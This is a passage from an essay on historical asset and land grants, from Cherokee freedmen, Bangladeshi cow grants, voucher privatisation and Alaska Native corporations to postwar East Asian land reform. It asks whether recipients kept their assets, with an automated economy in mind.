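The Cherokee who survived their expulsion rebuilt their nation in what is now Oklahoma. The Cherokee Nation allowed slavery and joined the Confederacy in 1861. After the war, the United States forced it to accept its former slaves as citizens. Citizenship gave them the right to claim any unused public land they could fence and farm. In the South, the proposal to give freed families "forty acres and a mule" came to nothing.

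*Free Land and Black Property Ownership* (Miller 2010) compares the Cherokee Nation with the rural South to estimate what land would have done for freed people outside the Nation. By 1880, 67.8 percent of Black men who headed households in the Cherokee Nation owned a farm, compared with 70.4 percent of other men. In the rural South, the figures were 12.3 and 52.1 percent. The racial gap was therefore 2.6 percentage points in the Cherokee Nation and 39.8 in the rural South, a difference of 37.2 points. Comparing the gaps, not just Black ownership rates, allows for the possibility that land was easier for everyone to get in the Cherokee Nation.

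The estimate depends on the assumption that the two places would otherwise have had similar gaps. Miller makes a fair case for this. Enslaved people had owned almost nothing in either place, and the value of livestock per person before the war was nearly the same: $123 in the Cherokee Nation and $119 in the South. The Cherokee had not wanted to make their former slaves citizens, and freed people there complained of violence, unfair trials and poor schools, as freed people in the South did.

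Black farmers in the Cherokee Nation owned about 25 acres on average, two-thirds as much as other farmers there, while Black farmers in the South owned about 9 acres, 17 percent as much as white farmers. Ownership also seems to have changed how people used the land. According to *Cherokee Freedmen, 40 Acres, and a Mule*, which summarises an early version of Miller's research, 60 percent of the Cherokee Nation's Black farmers had planted peach and apple trees by 1880, compared with 5 percent of Black landowners in the South. These trees take three to seven years to bear fruit, so planting them makes sense only for people who expect to keep the land that long.

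The advantage lasted for at least a generation. Miller traced 789 of the freed people and their families to the 1900 census and found that about 90 percent of adults in their farming households lived in a home the household owned, compared with 28 percent in Black farming households in the South. The Hoover Institution's *Forty Acres and (No) Mule Reduced Racial Inequality* (2022), a summary of Miller's later published article, reports that the freed people's children were also more likely to attend school and to be literate. Zack Foreman, who was born a slave, became one of the richest men in the territory, with large herds of cattle and his own railway line.

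These families had therefore changed their position relative to everyone else, but their positions relative to one another were much more stable. In another study based on the same records, Miller found that economic status was remarkably persistent among people who were adults in both 1880 and 1900. The children and grandchildren of the richest quarter of freed families were also more likely to be literate or attend school than those of the poorest quarter. Opening the land to an excluded group moved the whole group up, and richer families within it then passed on their advantages, as they usually do.

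The freed people also received more than a single grant of property. The US government gave them tools and seed and protected their claims against anyone who tried to drive them off. Their children could claim land too, because any citizen could fence an unused plot until Congress began to replace the system with private allotments in 1898.

The Southern Homestead Act of 1866 shows why this help matters. It opened public land in five states to Black Southerners without providing such help. Only about 4,000 Black families applied, and many of them failed. Applicants often had to travel to a distant office and pay for their own survey, then clear the land among hostile neighbours with little or no food, equipment or livestock.

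### The cow and the cart

In rural Bangladesh, the development organisation BRAC gave very poor women assets worth about $490, adjusted for local prices. They could choose from several bundles, and 91 percent chose one with a cow. BRAC also provided training, health support and help with living costs for the first 40 weeks, and encouraged the women to keep the animal for at least two years. In *Why Do People Stay Poor?* (2022), Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues studied about 6,000 poor households over eleven years. BRAC started the programme in 20 randomly chosen areas in 2007 and reached 20 others only after 2011.

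In these villages, one cluster of households had productive assets, such as animals, tools and land, worth around $15. Another had around $35,000 worth, and hardly any households fell in between. Women without assets worked irregularly as farm labourers or maids, while richer women raised livestock for much better returns. In the villages that had not yet received the programme, only 3 percent of poor households reached the assets of a typical middle-class household within four years.

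The poor women might have been less able, or they might have been in a poverty trap, where people stay poor because they start poor. To tell the two apart, Balboni and colleagues looked at how a household's assets changed from one period to the next:

*K(next) = s × A × f(K) + (1 − δ) × K*

Here *K* is what the household owns, *f(K)* is what it can produce with those assets, *A* is its skill and circumstances, *s* is the fraction it saves, and *δ* is the fraction of its assets that wears out or dies. A household grows richer when it saves more than it loses.

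A graph can plot a household's assets a few years from now against its assets today, with a diagonal line marking the points where nothing has changed. If extra assets always add less than the ones before, the curve starts above the diagonal, flattens and crosses it once. Households with the same abilities then end up with the same wealth, and a grant only gets them there sooner or wears off. A poverty trap has an S-shaped curve, which starts below the diagonal, rises steeply through it and then flattens. The point where the curve rises through the diagonal is a threshold. Households that start just below it lose assets over time, while those that start just above it gain them.

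For instance, suppose assets lose 10 percent of their value each year. A woman with a cow but no cart can sell milk only to her neighbours. Her assets are worth $480, she loses $48 and saves $30, so she has $462 a year later. Another woman has both a cow and a cart, so she can sell her milk in town. Her assets are worth $530, she loses $53 and saves $80, so she has $557 a year later.

These numbers are invented. The real threshold was about $504, slightly more than the price of a typical cow. The gift put about two-thirds of the women above it. Over the next four years, the assets of the women above the threshold grew by 16 percent on average, while the assets of those still below it shrank by 14 percent. The women below had typically missed the threshold by about $16, roughly the price of a cart or a shed. They could neither borrow the money nor rent a cart for market day.

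After eleven years, the gap in assets between women above and below the threshold had grown by more than $500 and was still widening. The women above it owned more land and spent more on their households. Balboni and colleagues estimate that 98 percent of the households had relied entirely on wage labour before the programme, although it was the best occupation for only 2 percent of them.

The threshold is less certain than the benefits of crossing it. BRAC's areas were chosen at random, but cart ownership wasn't random, so cart owners may have had more talent for raising cattle, which would have shown only once they had a cow. Balboni and colleagues point out that similar households in the comparison villages did not pull ahead, and that the results hold after allowing for differences in education and health. They also found that women who had some schooling or saved more could escape poverty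 with fewer assets, as the formula predicts. For hidden talent to explain the pattern, it would have to jump at the same level of wealth, which seems unlikely.

A household could escape extreme poverty without rising far in the village. When the study began, slightly less poor households, which did not qualify for a cow, owned about $700 in productive assets on average, middle-class households about $7,900, and the richest households about $43,000. A woman who built her assets up to $1,000 would have overtaken many of the slightly less poor households but almost none of the richest.

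### Why the poor gained in one place and not in another

The poorest Georgians kept nothing from a prize worth five years' wages, while many Bangladeshi women prospered after receiving a grant worth about a year and a half of their earnings. A larger grant is therefore not enough by itself. Access to credit doesn't explain the different outcomes either, since long-term loans were scarce in both places.

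A more convincing difference between the cases is why people were poor. A Georgian with very little money could still clear a small plot and grow food on it while working for others, so the men who remained landless may often have been those who were bad at farming or at keeping money. In Bangladesh, a poor woman could not get a cow however talented she was. In the Cherokee Nation, the law had stopped enslaved people from owning anything, so their poverty in 1866 was no evidence of how well they could manage a farm.

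On this reading, a grant changes where families end up when they are held back by a lack of property. If automation ended most wages, many capable people would become poor for that reason, and their position would be closer to that of the freed people or the Bangladeshi women than the poorest Georgians. The Georgia result is therefore not a good reason to assume they would waste a grant.

The grants that worked also came with support and were harder to turn into cash. Bangladeshi women received help with living costs, so they did not have to sell the cow to eat. Freed people in the Cherokee Nation could sell land, but only to other citizens. The Georgian winners could sell to anyone from the first day and received no seed, training or food. None of these studies varied the conditions separately, so it is hard to know how much of the difference in results those conditions explain.

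Both successful grants also let people change occupation. The cow turned a maid into a livestock farmer, and the land turned a sharecropper, who owed part of each harvest to a landlord, into an owner who kept all of it. In each case, much of the new income was pay for the owner's own work under better conditions. A machine that could do all farm work would remove that part of the gain, along with the extra earnings from the schooling that Cherokee freed people bought for their children. The freed people would still have had a home and land they could rent out, borrow against and leave to their heirs.

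### An asset that needs no worker

Oil under a family's farm is closer to the capital of an automated economy, because it pays the owner whether or not she works. *The Long Run Effects of Parental Wealth Shocks on Children* (2024) compares the children of American homesteaders who had oil discovered on their land with the children of those who did not. The oil did not appear to affect the children's education. Those who were younger when it was found later worked slightly less and were six percentage points more likely to live in a city. The paper also cites research finding that the children of American lottery winners were modestly more likely to attend college. These effects are fairly small for a windfall, though the children in both studies could also work for a living.

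Without wages, an asset of this kind could create a poverty trap of its own. Suppose a household needs $15,000 a year to live on, has no other income and earns 5 percent on its capital. A year later it has

*K(next year) = 1.05 × K − 15,000*

The threshold is $300,000, the sum whose returns exactly cover the household's expenses. A family that starts with $400,000 would have about $732,000 after thirty years. A family that starts with $200,000 would run out of money in about 23 years, even with no bad investments or luxury spending. This threshold depends on living expenses rather than the price of a cart, as in Bangladesh, and a child's investment account with a few thousand dollars in it would fall far short.

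A basic income of $15,000 would remove the threshold. After thirty years, the family that started with $200,000 would have about $864,000, and the family that started with $400,000 would have about $1.73 million. Neither family would be ruined, but the second would still be twice as rich.

The same arithmetic shows that whether a grant lasts can depend on a regular payment. Someone with no other income would spend a $50,000 grant in less than four years. If she also received the basic income and left the $50,000 invested, it would grow to about $216,000 in thirty years. Giving larger grants to people who start with nothing than to everyone else could also move them past other families, but only if they kept what they were given, which the poorest winners in Georgia apparently did not.

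## Do people keep the assets they are given?

The families freed from slavery in the Cherokee Nation kept their farms for a generation under a law that let them sell land only to other citizens of the Nation. The government later divided the land of the Cherokee and four neighbouring tribes into private plots. In 1908 Congress lifted the restrictions on sale from about half of that land, including everything the freed people owned, which allowed them to sell to anyone.

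Four larger distributions give a better idea of how long ownership stays spread out. Russia and Czechoslovakia gave their citizens vouchers for company shares in the early 1990s, the United States began dividing Native American reservations among individuals in 1887, and Alaska Natives received shares in new corporations in 1971. In the first three cases, people could sell their property immediately or eventually, and control of most of it passed to a much smaller group or to outsiders. Alaska Natives could not sell their shares, and more people hold them today than in the 1970s.

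### Vouchers in Russia

At the start of 1992, the Russian state owned nearly every company. According to Supyan, the argument for giving the companies away was that the whole population had helped build this wealth and so had a right to share it. From October, every citizen, including children, could collect a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. The holder could bid it for shares in a company, exchange it for shares in an investment fund, or sell it for cash.

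When Russia's voucher programme ended in 1994, more than 40 million Russians held shares in companies or funds, more than in the United States, according to The Moscow Times' *Vouchers Reflect Schism Over Privatization*. Most owned very little. In most companies, workers and managers could buy 51 percent of the voting shares at a low fixed price before the public auction. *Voucher privatization* (Boycko et al.) argues that politics largely dictated such details. Managers could have obstructed a programme that offered them nothing.

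Ordinary voucher holders lost out as a result. *Voucher Privatization Funds* reports that about 500 active funds collected 23.2 percent of all vouchers but ended up with only 5.7 percent of the ownership of the privatised companies. The funds had to bid at open auctions, where shares cost much more than insiders paid at closed auctions. In *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms*, Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski surveyed 148 funds with shares in about 5,000 companies and found that the funds had little influence over the companies because insiders dominated them.

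Many Russians who received privatization vouchers never became shareholders. The Moscow Times' *Jury Is Out on Voucher Privatization* says 30 percent of Russians sold their vouchers for cash and an estimated 46 percent invested them. Some investors lost their vouchers to swindlers, and others waited for dividends that never came. Over the following years, managers bought out many of their workers, and by the early 2000s a few financial and industrial groups dominated the largest companies.

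Those groups owed much of their wealth to a different policy. The state had kept large stakes in oil and metals companies, and in 1995 it pledged some of them to banks in return for loans. It did not repay the loans, and the banks sold the stakes cheaply, often to firms they were connected to. Several of Russia's most famous fortunes began with these rigged "loans-for-shares" deals. But the shares had belonged to the state, so the deals don't show whether people keep the assets a government gives them.

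### Czech investment funds

In Czechoslovakia, any adult could buy a book of voucher points for about a week's pay and bid the points for company shares. Fewer than one million people had registered by the original deadline at the end of 1991, according to *Market with Vouchers and Investment Funds*. Then in mid-January 1992 the Harvard Fund, a private company unconnected with the university, promised to buy back its investors' shares at ten times the price of the voucher book. Other funds made similar offers, and more than eight million people eventually took part. The guaranteed sale seems to have attracted them more than the prospect of owning part of a company.

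*Investment Privatization* counts 264 Czech funds by the end of the first round and reports that they gathered 72 percent of all points. In Russia, insiders had mostly kept the funds out of power, but the Czech funds became major shareholders in many companies. The danger to small investors then came from the firms that managed the funds.

A management firm typically earned a fixed percentage of the value of the fund's investments. Suppose the fee is 2 percent a year and the fund owns a fifth of a factory. If the managers raise the factory's value by 100 million crowns, the fund gains 20 million and their annual fee rises by 400,000. If they instead get the factory to sell machinery worth 100 million crowns to their own company for almost nothing, they make nearly 100 million and lose 400,000 a year in fees. Czechs called this kind of sale "tunnelling", and weak protection for minority shareholders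 made it hard to stop.

Economists still disagree about how common tunnelling was. Where it happened, a household could keep every share it had received and still lose most of the value. A ban on sales would not have helped, and might have made things worse by trapping people in a fund they could see was losing money.

Control of the companies became concentrated within a few years. Kočenda's *Development of Ownership Structure and its Effect on Performance* found that a few owners already held much of the typical privatised company in 1996, and concentration rose steadily until 1999. The largest owner usually had the decisive say. Industrial companies increased their holdings most.

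### Reservation land after 1887

The Dawes Act divided land that Native American tribes already owned. Heads of household generally received 160 acres each and single adults 80. The government then declared much of the remaining land "surplus" and sold it to settlers.

To protect the new owners from speculators, the government held each plot in trust for 25 years. The owner could use the land during that time without paying tax on it, but could not sell it. After that she was to receive full legal title, known as a fee patent, and could do as she liked with the land. But the Burke Act of 1906 allowed officials to grant full title early to anyone they considered "competent". *Competency Commissions and Indian Land Policy, 1913-1920* describes how, in the following decade, the government sent commissions to reservations to look for such people.

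Officials issued more than 32,000 of these titles between 1906 and 1920, covering 4.2 million acres, according to McMillen (2025). Over nearly two decades, they imposed about 10,000 on people without their consent. The University of Virginia's *Land Sales* quotes Neda Laura Parker, a Comanche landowner, as saying in 1925, "I never asked for a patent fee." Full title made land taxable, and the county could seize it if the owner didn't pay the tax. A family that grew its own food might have little cash to pay with. Other owners mortgaged their plots and lost them when they couldn't repay.

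Many people did sell. The Commissioner of Indian Affairs reported that at least 60 percent of those who received full title in 1907 and 1908 sold their land and soon squandered the money. The word "squandered" deserves some suspicion, because the officials who made that judgment regarded Native Americans as wards. The same office had approved 2,676 of 2,744 applications, relying on a local superintendent's word that the applicant could manage his own affairs.

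Native American land shrank by about two-thirds, from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, according to the Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History*, though EBSCO puts the second figure at 52 million. Most of the loss was "surplus" land that no individual ever received, according to FEMA's *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)*, so the total does not show the rate at which people give up their assets. The plots that individuals did receive were much safer in trust than out of it. In 1934 Congress ended allotment and left the remaining trust plots in trust indefinitely.

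### Alaska's unsaleable shares

In 1971 Congress settled the land claims of Alaska Natives by transferring about 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion to new corporations, or about 560 acres and $12,400 for each original shareholder. Most shareholders received 100 shares in one of 12 regional corporations, and many also received shares in a village corporation. A thirteenth regional corporation served people who lived outside Alaska. (These corporations are separate from the Alaska Permanent Fund, the state oil fund that pays dividends to residents of any background.) Shareholders could leave their shares to heirs but could not legally sell them for 20 years.

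As 1991 approached, many people feared that outsiders would buy the corporations and their land. Congress passed a bill that extended the ban on selling shares until each corporation's shareholders voted to lift it. The Interior and Justice Departments and the White House budget office urged President Reagan to veto the bill, but it became law. Bryan (1988), writing from the White House counsel's office in *Enrolled Bill H.R. 278*, agreed with them as a matter of policy, objecting that Congress had promised people a fair price for their shares in 1991 and that the bill treated them as needing protection from themselves. The budget office and the Interior Department also suspected that the bill's Native supporters were mainly the corporations' directors, who had their own reasons to want a ban.

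The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, found in *Regional Alaska Native Corporations* (2012) that none of the corporations had voted to allow share sales. The number of shareholders had risen from about 79,000 to 111,000, partly because owners had divided their shares among relatives through gifts and inheritance, and because some corporations had issued new shares. Of the four distributions, this is the only one in which the recipients and their families still own the whole asset a generation later.

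The shares have paid modest sums. From 2001 to 2010, a person with 100 shares typically received between $3,400 and $10,000 in total, or $340 to $1,000 a year. The lowest total for the decade was $550 and the highest was about $60,000. Corporations also paid for scholarships, funerals and extra benefits for the elderly, and some gave shareholders priority for jobs.

The regional corporations had done very badly in the years before 1991. They lost about $380 million in business operations between 1973 and 1993, or 80 percent of their original cash, according to Colt (2001), in *Alaska Natives and the "New Harpoon"*. Colt found that jobs for shareholders were important at only three of the twelve corporations, so sacrificing profits to employ shareholders does not explain the losses at most of them. The federal government helped the rest to survive. In the 1980s it let them sell their tax losses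 to profitable companies, which by some accounts raised $425 million, and it later gave them special access to government contracts. By 2010 the twelve had combined revenues of almost $8.2 billion.

This history is a fairly strong argument for the ban. If the ban had ended in 1991, shareholders could have sold just as many corporations were struggling, and the buyers would have collected the later dividends. But nobody in 1991 could have been sure that the corporations would recover, and the thirteenth never did. It has been insolvent since 2007, and the ban kept its shareholders from selling while their shares were still worth something.

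### What a ban on sale costs

The reservations offer the best measure of what owners lose when they can't sell or borrow. Dippel, Frye and Leonard (2020), in *Property Rights without Transfer Rights*, used satellite images to compare trust plots with saleable ones within two-by-two-mile areas, where land quality is similar. In the 2024 version of the paper, Dippel and colleagues found that saleable plots were 13 percent more likely to have buildings or other development and had 35 percent more land under crops. They roughly estimated in 2020 that full title adds between $156,000 and $762,000 to the value of a 160-acre plot.

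One reason is that banks won't accept trust land as security for a loan, because they cannot seize it. Dippel and colleagues note that Native Americans have by far the highest rate of mobile-home ownership in the country, since a lender can repossess a mobile home. The problem has also arisen outside the United States. Until reforms in the 1990s, Mexican villagers could not sell the farm plots they had received from the state.

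Inheritance causes another problem by splitting trust plots among more and more owners. When the owner of an ordinary farm dies, the heirs can sell it and divide the money, or one can take out a mortgage and buy out the rest. Heirs to a trust plot can do neither, so they all become part-owners, and so do their own heirs. The average trust plot now has 13 claimants. In 1987 one 40-acre plot had 439 owners, two-thirds of whom received less than a dollar a year in rent.

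These findings describe land use, and the satellite images don't show who benefits. If a settler bought a plot from a Comanche family in 1920 and planted wheat on it, that would count as a success for saleable title. The study also finds that from 1974 to 2012, buildings and other development spread about as fast on land owned by whole tribes as on saleable land, although tribes generally can't sell trust land either. Divided ownership may therefore do more of the damage than the ban on sales. A corporation whose shares nobody can sell avoids that problem because its land has a single owner.

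A shareholder in Alaska can't spread her risk. A family's dividends depended on which corporation its members had joined in the 1970s, and one corporation paid more than a hundred times as much as another between 2001 and 2010. Congress had foreseen part of this problem and required the 12 corporations to share 70 percent of their timber and mineral revenue, but large gaps remained. In an automated economy, a government could avoid this kind of inherited luck by giving people unsaleable shares in a broad fund instead of giving each town unsaleable shares in its local data centre.

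She can't sell her shares, either. Six of the corporations reported a value for their shares in 2010, and the figures imply that 100 shares were worth between about $8,300 and nearly $100,000 on paper. Some shareholders told GAO that this value meant little to them because they could not turn it into money. Shareholders can vote to lift the ban on sales, but that does not help one who needs cash when most of the others do not.

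The ban also protects managers. When a listed company does badly, its share price falls, and an outsider can buy enough shares to replace the board. Alaska's regional corporations have no share price. Their shareholders elect the directors but have few other ways to discipline them, and the corporations are exempt from federal securities laws. GAO identified lawsuits over election material, and every court that had reached a decision had sided with the corporation. GAO also wanted to ask shareholders how satisfied they were, but the corporations declined to provide their names.

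It is hard to know how much the ban contributed to the early losses, because every corporation had one and there is no similar group without it to compare them with. The ban may not have caused all of them, since managers stripped companies of their assets in the Czech case even though investors in the funds could sell. Small owners need audits, enforceable rights and some way to remove managers whether or not they can sell.

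### The children born too late

The 1971 settlement gave shares only to people alive on the day it became law. A study for the Government of Canada pointed out that this divided Alaska Natives into those with shares and those without. Younger people could inherit shares, but the number they received depended on how many their relatives had and how many heirs they left. Angela Michaud, for instance, had a single share in the Sealaska corporation, a gift from her grandmother.

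The amendments that extended the ban on sales also let shareholders vote to issue new shares to younger people. Sealaska's shareholders did so, and in 2022 they voted to drop the rule that these new shareholders must have at least one-quarter Native ancestry. Michaud, the first to enrol after that vote, received 100 shares (KTOO, 2022). She holds them for life and can't leave them to her children, but her children can enrol for their own when they come of age.

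By 2025 six of the 12 corporations had opened their rolls, according to Bering Straits Native Corporation's *Shareholder Resolution* (2025). Three more voted to do so that October, including Bristol Bay Native Corporation, where about 86 percent of the votes were in favour. Like Bering Straits, Chugach Alaska Corporation offers approved applicants 50 shares, according to its *Opening the Rolls*. Bristol Bay offers 20. When a Bristol Bay descendant dies, the corporation takes back the shares and gives them to someone younger, its chief executive said in KDLG's *Bristol Bay Native Corporation opens enrollment to descendants* (2025).

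This is a working example of a grant that renews itself in every generation without a new tax, but it dilutes the existing owners' shares. Bristol Bay began with about 5,500 shareholders, who would have held 550,000 shares. If all of the roughly 12,000 eligible descendants claimed 20 each, there would be 240,000 more, and the same total payout would provide about 30 percent less per share. The corporation would have to pay out 44 percent more to keep the dividend per share from falling. Bristol Bay's shareholders discussed the idea for decades before agreeing to it, and they chose a small grant to limit the loss. The original shares remain inheritable, so an only child of two original shareholders could still inherit 200.

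### Letting people sell a little

The most common compromise is delayed vesting, under which owners may sell only after a set time. The Dawes Act's 25-year trust and Alaska's original 20-year ban on sales both worked this way. Politicians changed both before they expired, ending the trust early for many people who wanted to keep it and extending Alaska's ban for everyone, including people who had counted on selling. A delay also doesn't make owners less likely to sell once it ends, because someone who is poor on that day is as likely to need the money as she was at the start. Releasing a small part of the holding each year would at least prevent everyone from selling at once.

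The law could also let people sell a few years of income from an asset while keeping the asset itself. Owners of trust land can do this by leasing it, with the government's approval. Suppose an Alaskan shareholder who expects $500 a year could sell her next five years of dividends. At 8 percent interest, she would get about $2,000 now, and her dividends would start again in the sixth year. She would keep her vote throughout. The law would have to limit how far ahead she could sell, because someone who repeatedly sold the next five years of dividends would own shares for life but rarely receive a dividend when it was due.

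American law contains a third compromise. If an Alaska Native corporation lifts its ban on selling shares, *Sec. 1629d* allows the board to give the corporation, or the corporation and the seller's close Native relatives, the first right to buy them on reasonable terms. The seller gets her money and outsiders stay out, provided the corporation or the relatives have enough cash. But the richest families within the group could still accumulate shares. The corporation could avoid this by cancelling the shares it buys back or reissuing them to the young.

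### When selling makes sense

All of these restrictions are based on the assumption that selling is usually a mistake. Dippel and colleagues put the word "mistakes" in quotation marks because it is rarely clear whether a voluntary sale is a mistake. Someone who owes $1,000 at 40 percent interest pays $400 a year. If she also has $1,000 in shares that return 7 percent, selling them to clear the debt leaves her $330 a year better off. In Bangladesh, a woman just below the poverty threshold would have gained more from a cart than from almost any share portfolio.

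Russians also had reasons to sell their vouchers, because prices were rising extremely fast and the vouchers' value depended on companies that insiders controlled. Many investors later received poor returns, which suggests that taking the cash was often sensible. A ban on sales would have kept these people on the list of shareholders without giving them more control or, in many cases, more money.

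This reply is persuasive about the individual seller, but if millions of poor people have good reasons to sell, ownership will still become concentrated, and Trammell and Ho's concern about the harm to everyone else still applies. Also, when many people need money at the same time and few buyers have any, prices may be so low that even a sensible decision to sell transfers a great deal of wealth to the buyers.

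A Russian worker who sold her voucher in 1993 could in principle buy shares later with her wages, an option that people without wages would not have. A basic income that covered food and rent would prevent many forced sales, but people could still sell for other reasons, such as to clear a debt or move to another city.

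## Did land reform break the power of the old owners?

None of those four distributions took property from rich private owners. The governments of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan did in the decade after the Second World War, when they made landlords sell farmland cheaply to the tenants who worked it. Supporters credit these reforms with ending the landlords' political power, giving tenants' children a better start and setting off decades of rapid growth. There is good evidence that the landlords lost their political power, less evidence that the children benefited, and only weak evidence that the reforms caused the growth.

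### How the landlords lost their land

Before Japan's reform, landlords commonly took 50 to 60 percent of a tenant's crop as rent, according to *A Taste of Communists' Own Medicine* (Chiang, Fan and Hsu, 2025). From 1947, absentee landlords had to sell all their land to the government, which resold it to the tenants. Landlords who lived locally could keep about one hectare of rented land, or more on the northern island of Hokkaido.

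The government paid landlords 40 times the yearly rent for rice paddies and 48 times for dry fields, plus a small supplement. It used rents fixed in 1945, although prices had since risen many times over. Based on the average figures in Kitamura (2022), *Tillers of Prosperity*, a landlord who gave up three hectares of dry fields received about 17,400 yen, roughly two months' pay for an industrial worker in 1950. Some landlords took bonds that ran for up to 30 years at 3.6 percent interest. Prices more than doubled between 1947 and 1949, so the bonds lost over half their value. The tenants' debts shrank just as fast, and most tenants finished paying within a year or two.

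South Korea's reform of 1950 let a household keep up to three hectares if it farmed them itself. Tenants paid for the land they received with 30 percent of a year's crop annually for five years, or one and a half years' output in total (Park 2013, *Land Reform in Korea*). The government gave landlords bonds denominated in rice, which should have protected them from inflation. But it repaid the bonds late, in cash and at its own official rice price, while wholesale prices in Seoul rose more than ninefold from 1950 to 1951 during the Korean War. At market prices, landlords received about a quarter of what the bonds had promised. The state collected the tenants' payments in rice and kept about half the proceeds. Many landlords avoided the bonds by selling privately, and tenants bought about twice as much land that way as they received under the law.

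Taiwan's ruling Nationalist Party, the Kuomintang (KMT), had just lost the Chinese civil war. *Land Reform in Taiwan, 1950-1961* (Kim and Wang 2024) describes how the KMT capped rents in 1949 at 37.5 percent of the harvest, down from an average of about 57 percent. From 1951 it sold tenants public land, most of it confiscated from Japanese owners, for two and a half years' output. In 1953 it made private landlords give up any land above about three hectares of average paddy, and paid them in bonds and shares in state-owned companies. Chiang and colleagues estimate that tenants paid about 32 percent of the land's market value. They add that the government overvalued the bonds and shares, which ordinary holders found hard to sell.

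The share of farmland worked by tenants fell from 46 to 10 percent in Japan and from 41 to 10 percent in Taiwan. In South Korea, where tenants worked 64 percent of farmland in 1945, the government abolished tenancy outright, though some tenancy continued illegally.

### Who held power afterwards

South Korea's landlords collapsed as a class. The government had hoped they would become industrialists, and let them use their bonds to buy factories the Japanese had left behind. Few managed it. Park cites a survey of 418 large landlords in the south-west, of whom only 47 became industrial capitalists. Five others took over a textile factory but lost it within a year because they lacked the cash to run it.

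Most of the rest sold their bonds, often to pay for food and lodging during the war. A new group of businessmen bought the bonds and used them at face value to pay for the factories. The chairman of Doosan, now one of South Korea's large family conglomerates, bought a brewery partly with bonds that had cost 30 percent of their face value. Land bonds covered more than two-fifths of the price of the former Japanese companies that the government sold. The reform therefore spread farmland widely while helping a few people acquire much of the country's industry.

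In Japan and Taiwan, the new landowners came to support conservative or ruling parties. Chiang and colleagues compared about 6,400 Japanese localities in the 1955 election, accounting for how each had voted in 1947. Where the share of households given land was 25 percentage points higher, right-wing parties won about 1.5 points more of the vote and the Socialists about 1.5 points less. In a survey that year, tenants' sons also leaned right. Gratitude doesn't explain this, because a Socialist prime minister was in office when the transfers began.

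In Taiwan, the KMT's vote share in elections between 1972 and 1980 was about half a percentage point higher for each additional percentage point of households that had received land. Those elections came some two decades after the reform, and the KMT often manipulated them, so the figure is less reliable than the Japanese one. Surveys also found that people in areas with more recipients were more likely to agree that opposition parties make politics chaotic. Chiang and colleagues conclude that the new owners wanted stability to protect what they had gained. This helped the KMT, which kept Taiwan under martial law until 1987 and allowed no real opposition party, so tenants who had escaped their landlords still had little control over the state.

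### What happened to the tenants' children

South Korean primary school enrolment rose from 22 percent in 1938 to 61 percent in 1955. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Land Reform, Agricultural Productivity, and Human Capital Accumulation*, found that it rose only 0.3 to 1 percentage point more in counties where the share of land worked by tenants had been 10 percentage points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence linking tenancy to secondary schooling is stronger.

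Their model of the reform shows larger effects. Landless households' incomes more than triple, and the share of their children in primary school rises from almost none to 21 percent. Among landowners who were poor farmers and had relied on rent, that share falls from 42 to 33 percent. The gap shrinks from about 42 points to 11, which would be a substantial change in relative positions. But this is a simulation, and it accounts for only about a third of the actual rise in primary enrolment.

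Some landlords kept their standing. The government paid educational foundations twice the normal rate for their land, and Park describes how landlords gave their estates to such foundations and became respected founders of schools. The number of private universities rose from 23 in 1947 to 49 in 1953, though nobody knows how much of that growth the higher rate caused.

In Japan, land ownership seems to have helped children leave farming. Cheap power tillers went on sale in the late 1950s, and Kitamura found that places with more owner-farmers bought more of them and then saw more of their young people move to the cities. The effect was larger where more farmers belonged to the cooperatives that made loans, probably because owners could borrow against their land. Most of those who left were daughters and younger sons, who were less needed at home because of the machines. In Taiwan, Kim and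 Wang found that the break-up of private estates moved women into factories, especially textile mills, because the new farms were too small to employ them. In both countries, the next generation left farming for wage work, which a fully automated economy would not offer.

### Did the reforms cause the growth?

Taiwan's rice yields rose by more than 40 percent between 1950 and 1961, and historians have long attributed much of the increase to land reform. To test this, Kim and Wang compared townships with more Japanese-owned land to those with less. For the private estates, they compared townships with a lot of land in holdings just above the three-hectare limit to townships with more land in holdings just below it.

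The sale of public land raised yields by about 6 percent in the average township, roughly a sixth of the total increase. Farmers on that land had previously had to grow sugar cane for a state company, and as owners they could plant a second rice crop instead. The break-up of private estates, the most celebrated part of the reform, had no detectable effect on yields. It shrank the median farm in the average township from about 0.5 hectares to 0.2. A farm that size could produce about 480 kilograms of rice a year, too little to feed one adult. Kim and Wang think that fertiliser, much of it funded by American aid, and better rice varieties did more to raise yields.

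The Korean evidence is more favourable. Kim and Lee find that yields grew about 5 percentage points more in counties where tenants had worked 10 percentage points more of the land. Most Korean tenants gave half their crop to the landlord. If extra weeding produced another 100 kilograms of rice, a tenant kept 50, so he would do it only if 50 kilograms was worth the effort. As an owner he kept all 100. In Kim and Lee's model, this raises output per hectare by 9 percent. If tenants had already been keeping 80 percent of the crop, though, the reform would have lowered output, because the limit on farm size also stops the best farmers from expanding. Taiwanese tenants traditionally paid a fixed quantity of rice and kept the rest, which may be another reason ownership raised yields so little there.

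Park doubts that even the Korean reform raised output by itself. Landlords had paid for seed, fertiliser and equipment worth about a fifth of the harvest, and the new owners were too poor to replace that spending. Kim and Lee also compare yields from 1933 and 1960, and two wars took place between those years.

Economists disagree about Japan as well. *Agricultural land reform in postwar Japan* (Kawagoe 1999) concludes that farming grew after the war for reasons other than the reform, and *The Fable of Land Reform* argues that the reform slowed productivity growth by banning leases, which had served as a form of credit. Kitamura is more positive, but estimates that output per worker up to 1965 would have been only about 1 percent lower if farms had stayed as short of machinery as before the war. The case for these reforms must therefore rest mainly on who gained and who lost.

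### When governments take land from the rich

The governments of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had unusual freedom to act against landlords. American forces occupied Japan and, until 1948, South Korea. Korean landlords had lost public respect by cooperating with Japanese rule. The KMT came from the mainland and had few ties to Taiwan's landowners. Communists in China and North Korea were also winning over peasants with promises of land, and the KMT's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, urged his officials to give the communists "a taste of their own medicine". In India, the Philippines and South Vietnam, where landlords had close ties to politicians, governments only partly carried out similar reforms, according to a paper by Chiang and colleagues.

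The political scientist Michael Albertus found in *Autocracy and Redistribution* that governments have redistributed land more often under dictatorship than under democracy. Although poor voters usually outnumber landlords, democracies have legislatures, courts and other institutions that landlords can use to block reform. A dictator faces fewer obstacles, but he has a reason to redistribute land only if his own supporters are separate from the landowning elite and that elite might threaten him. Albertus lists foreign occupation as one cause of such a split.

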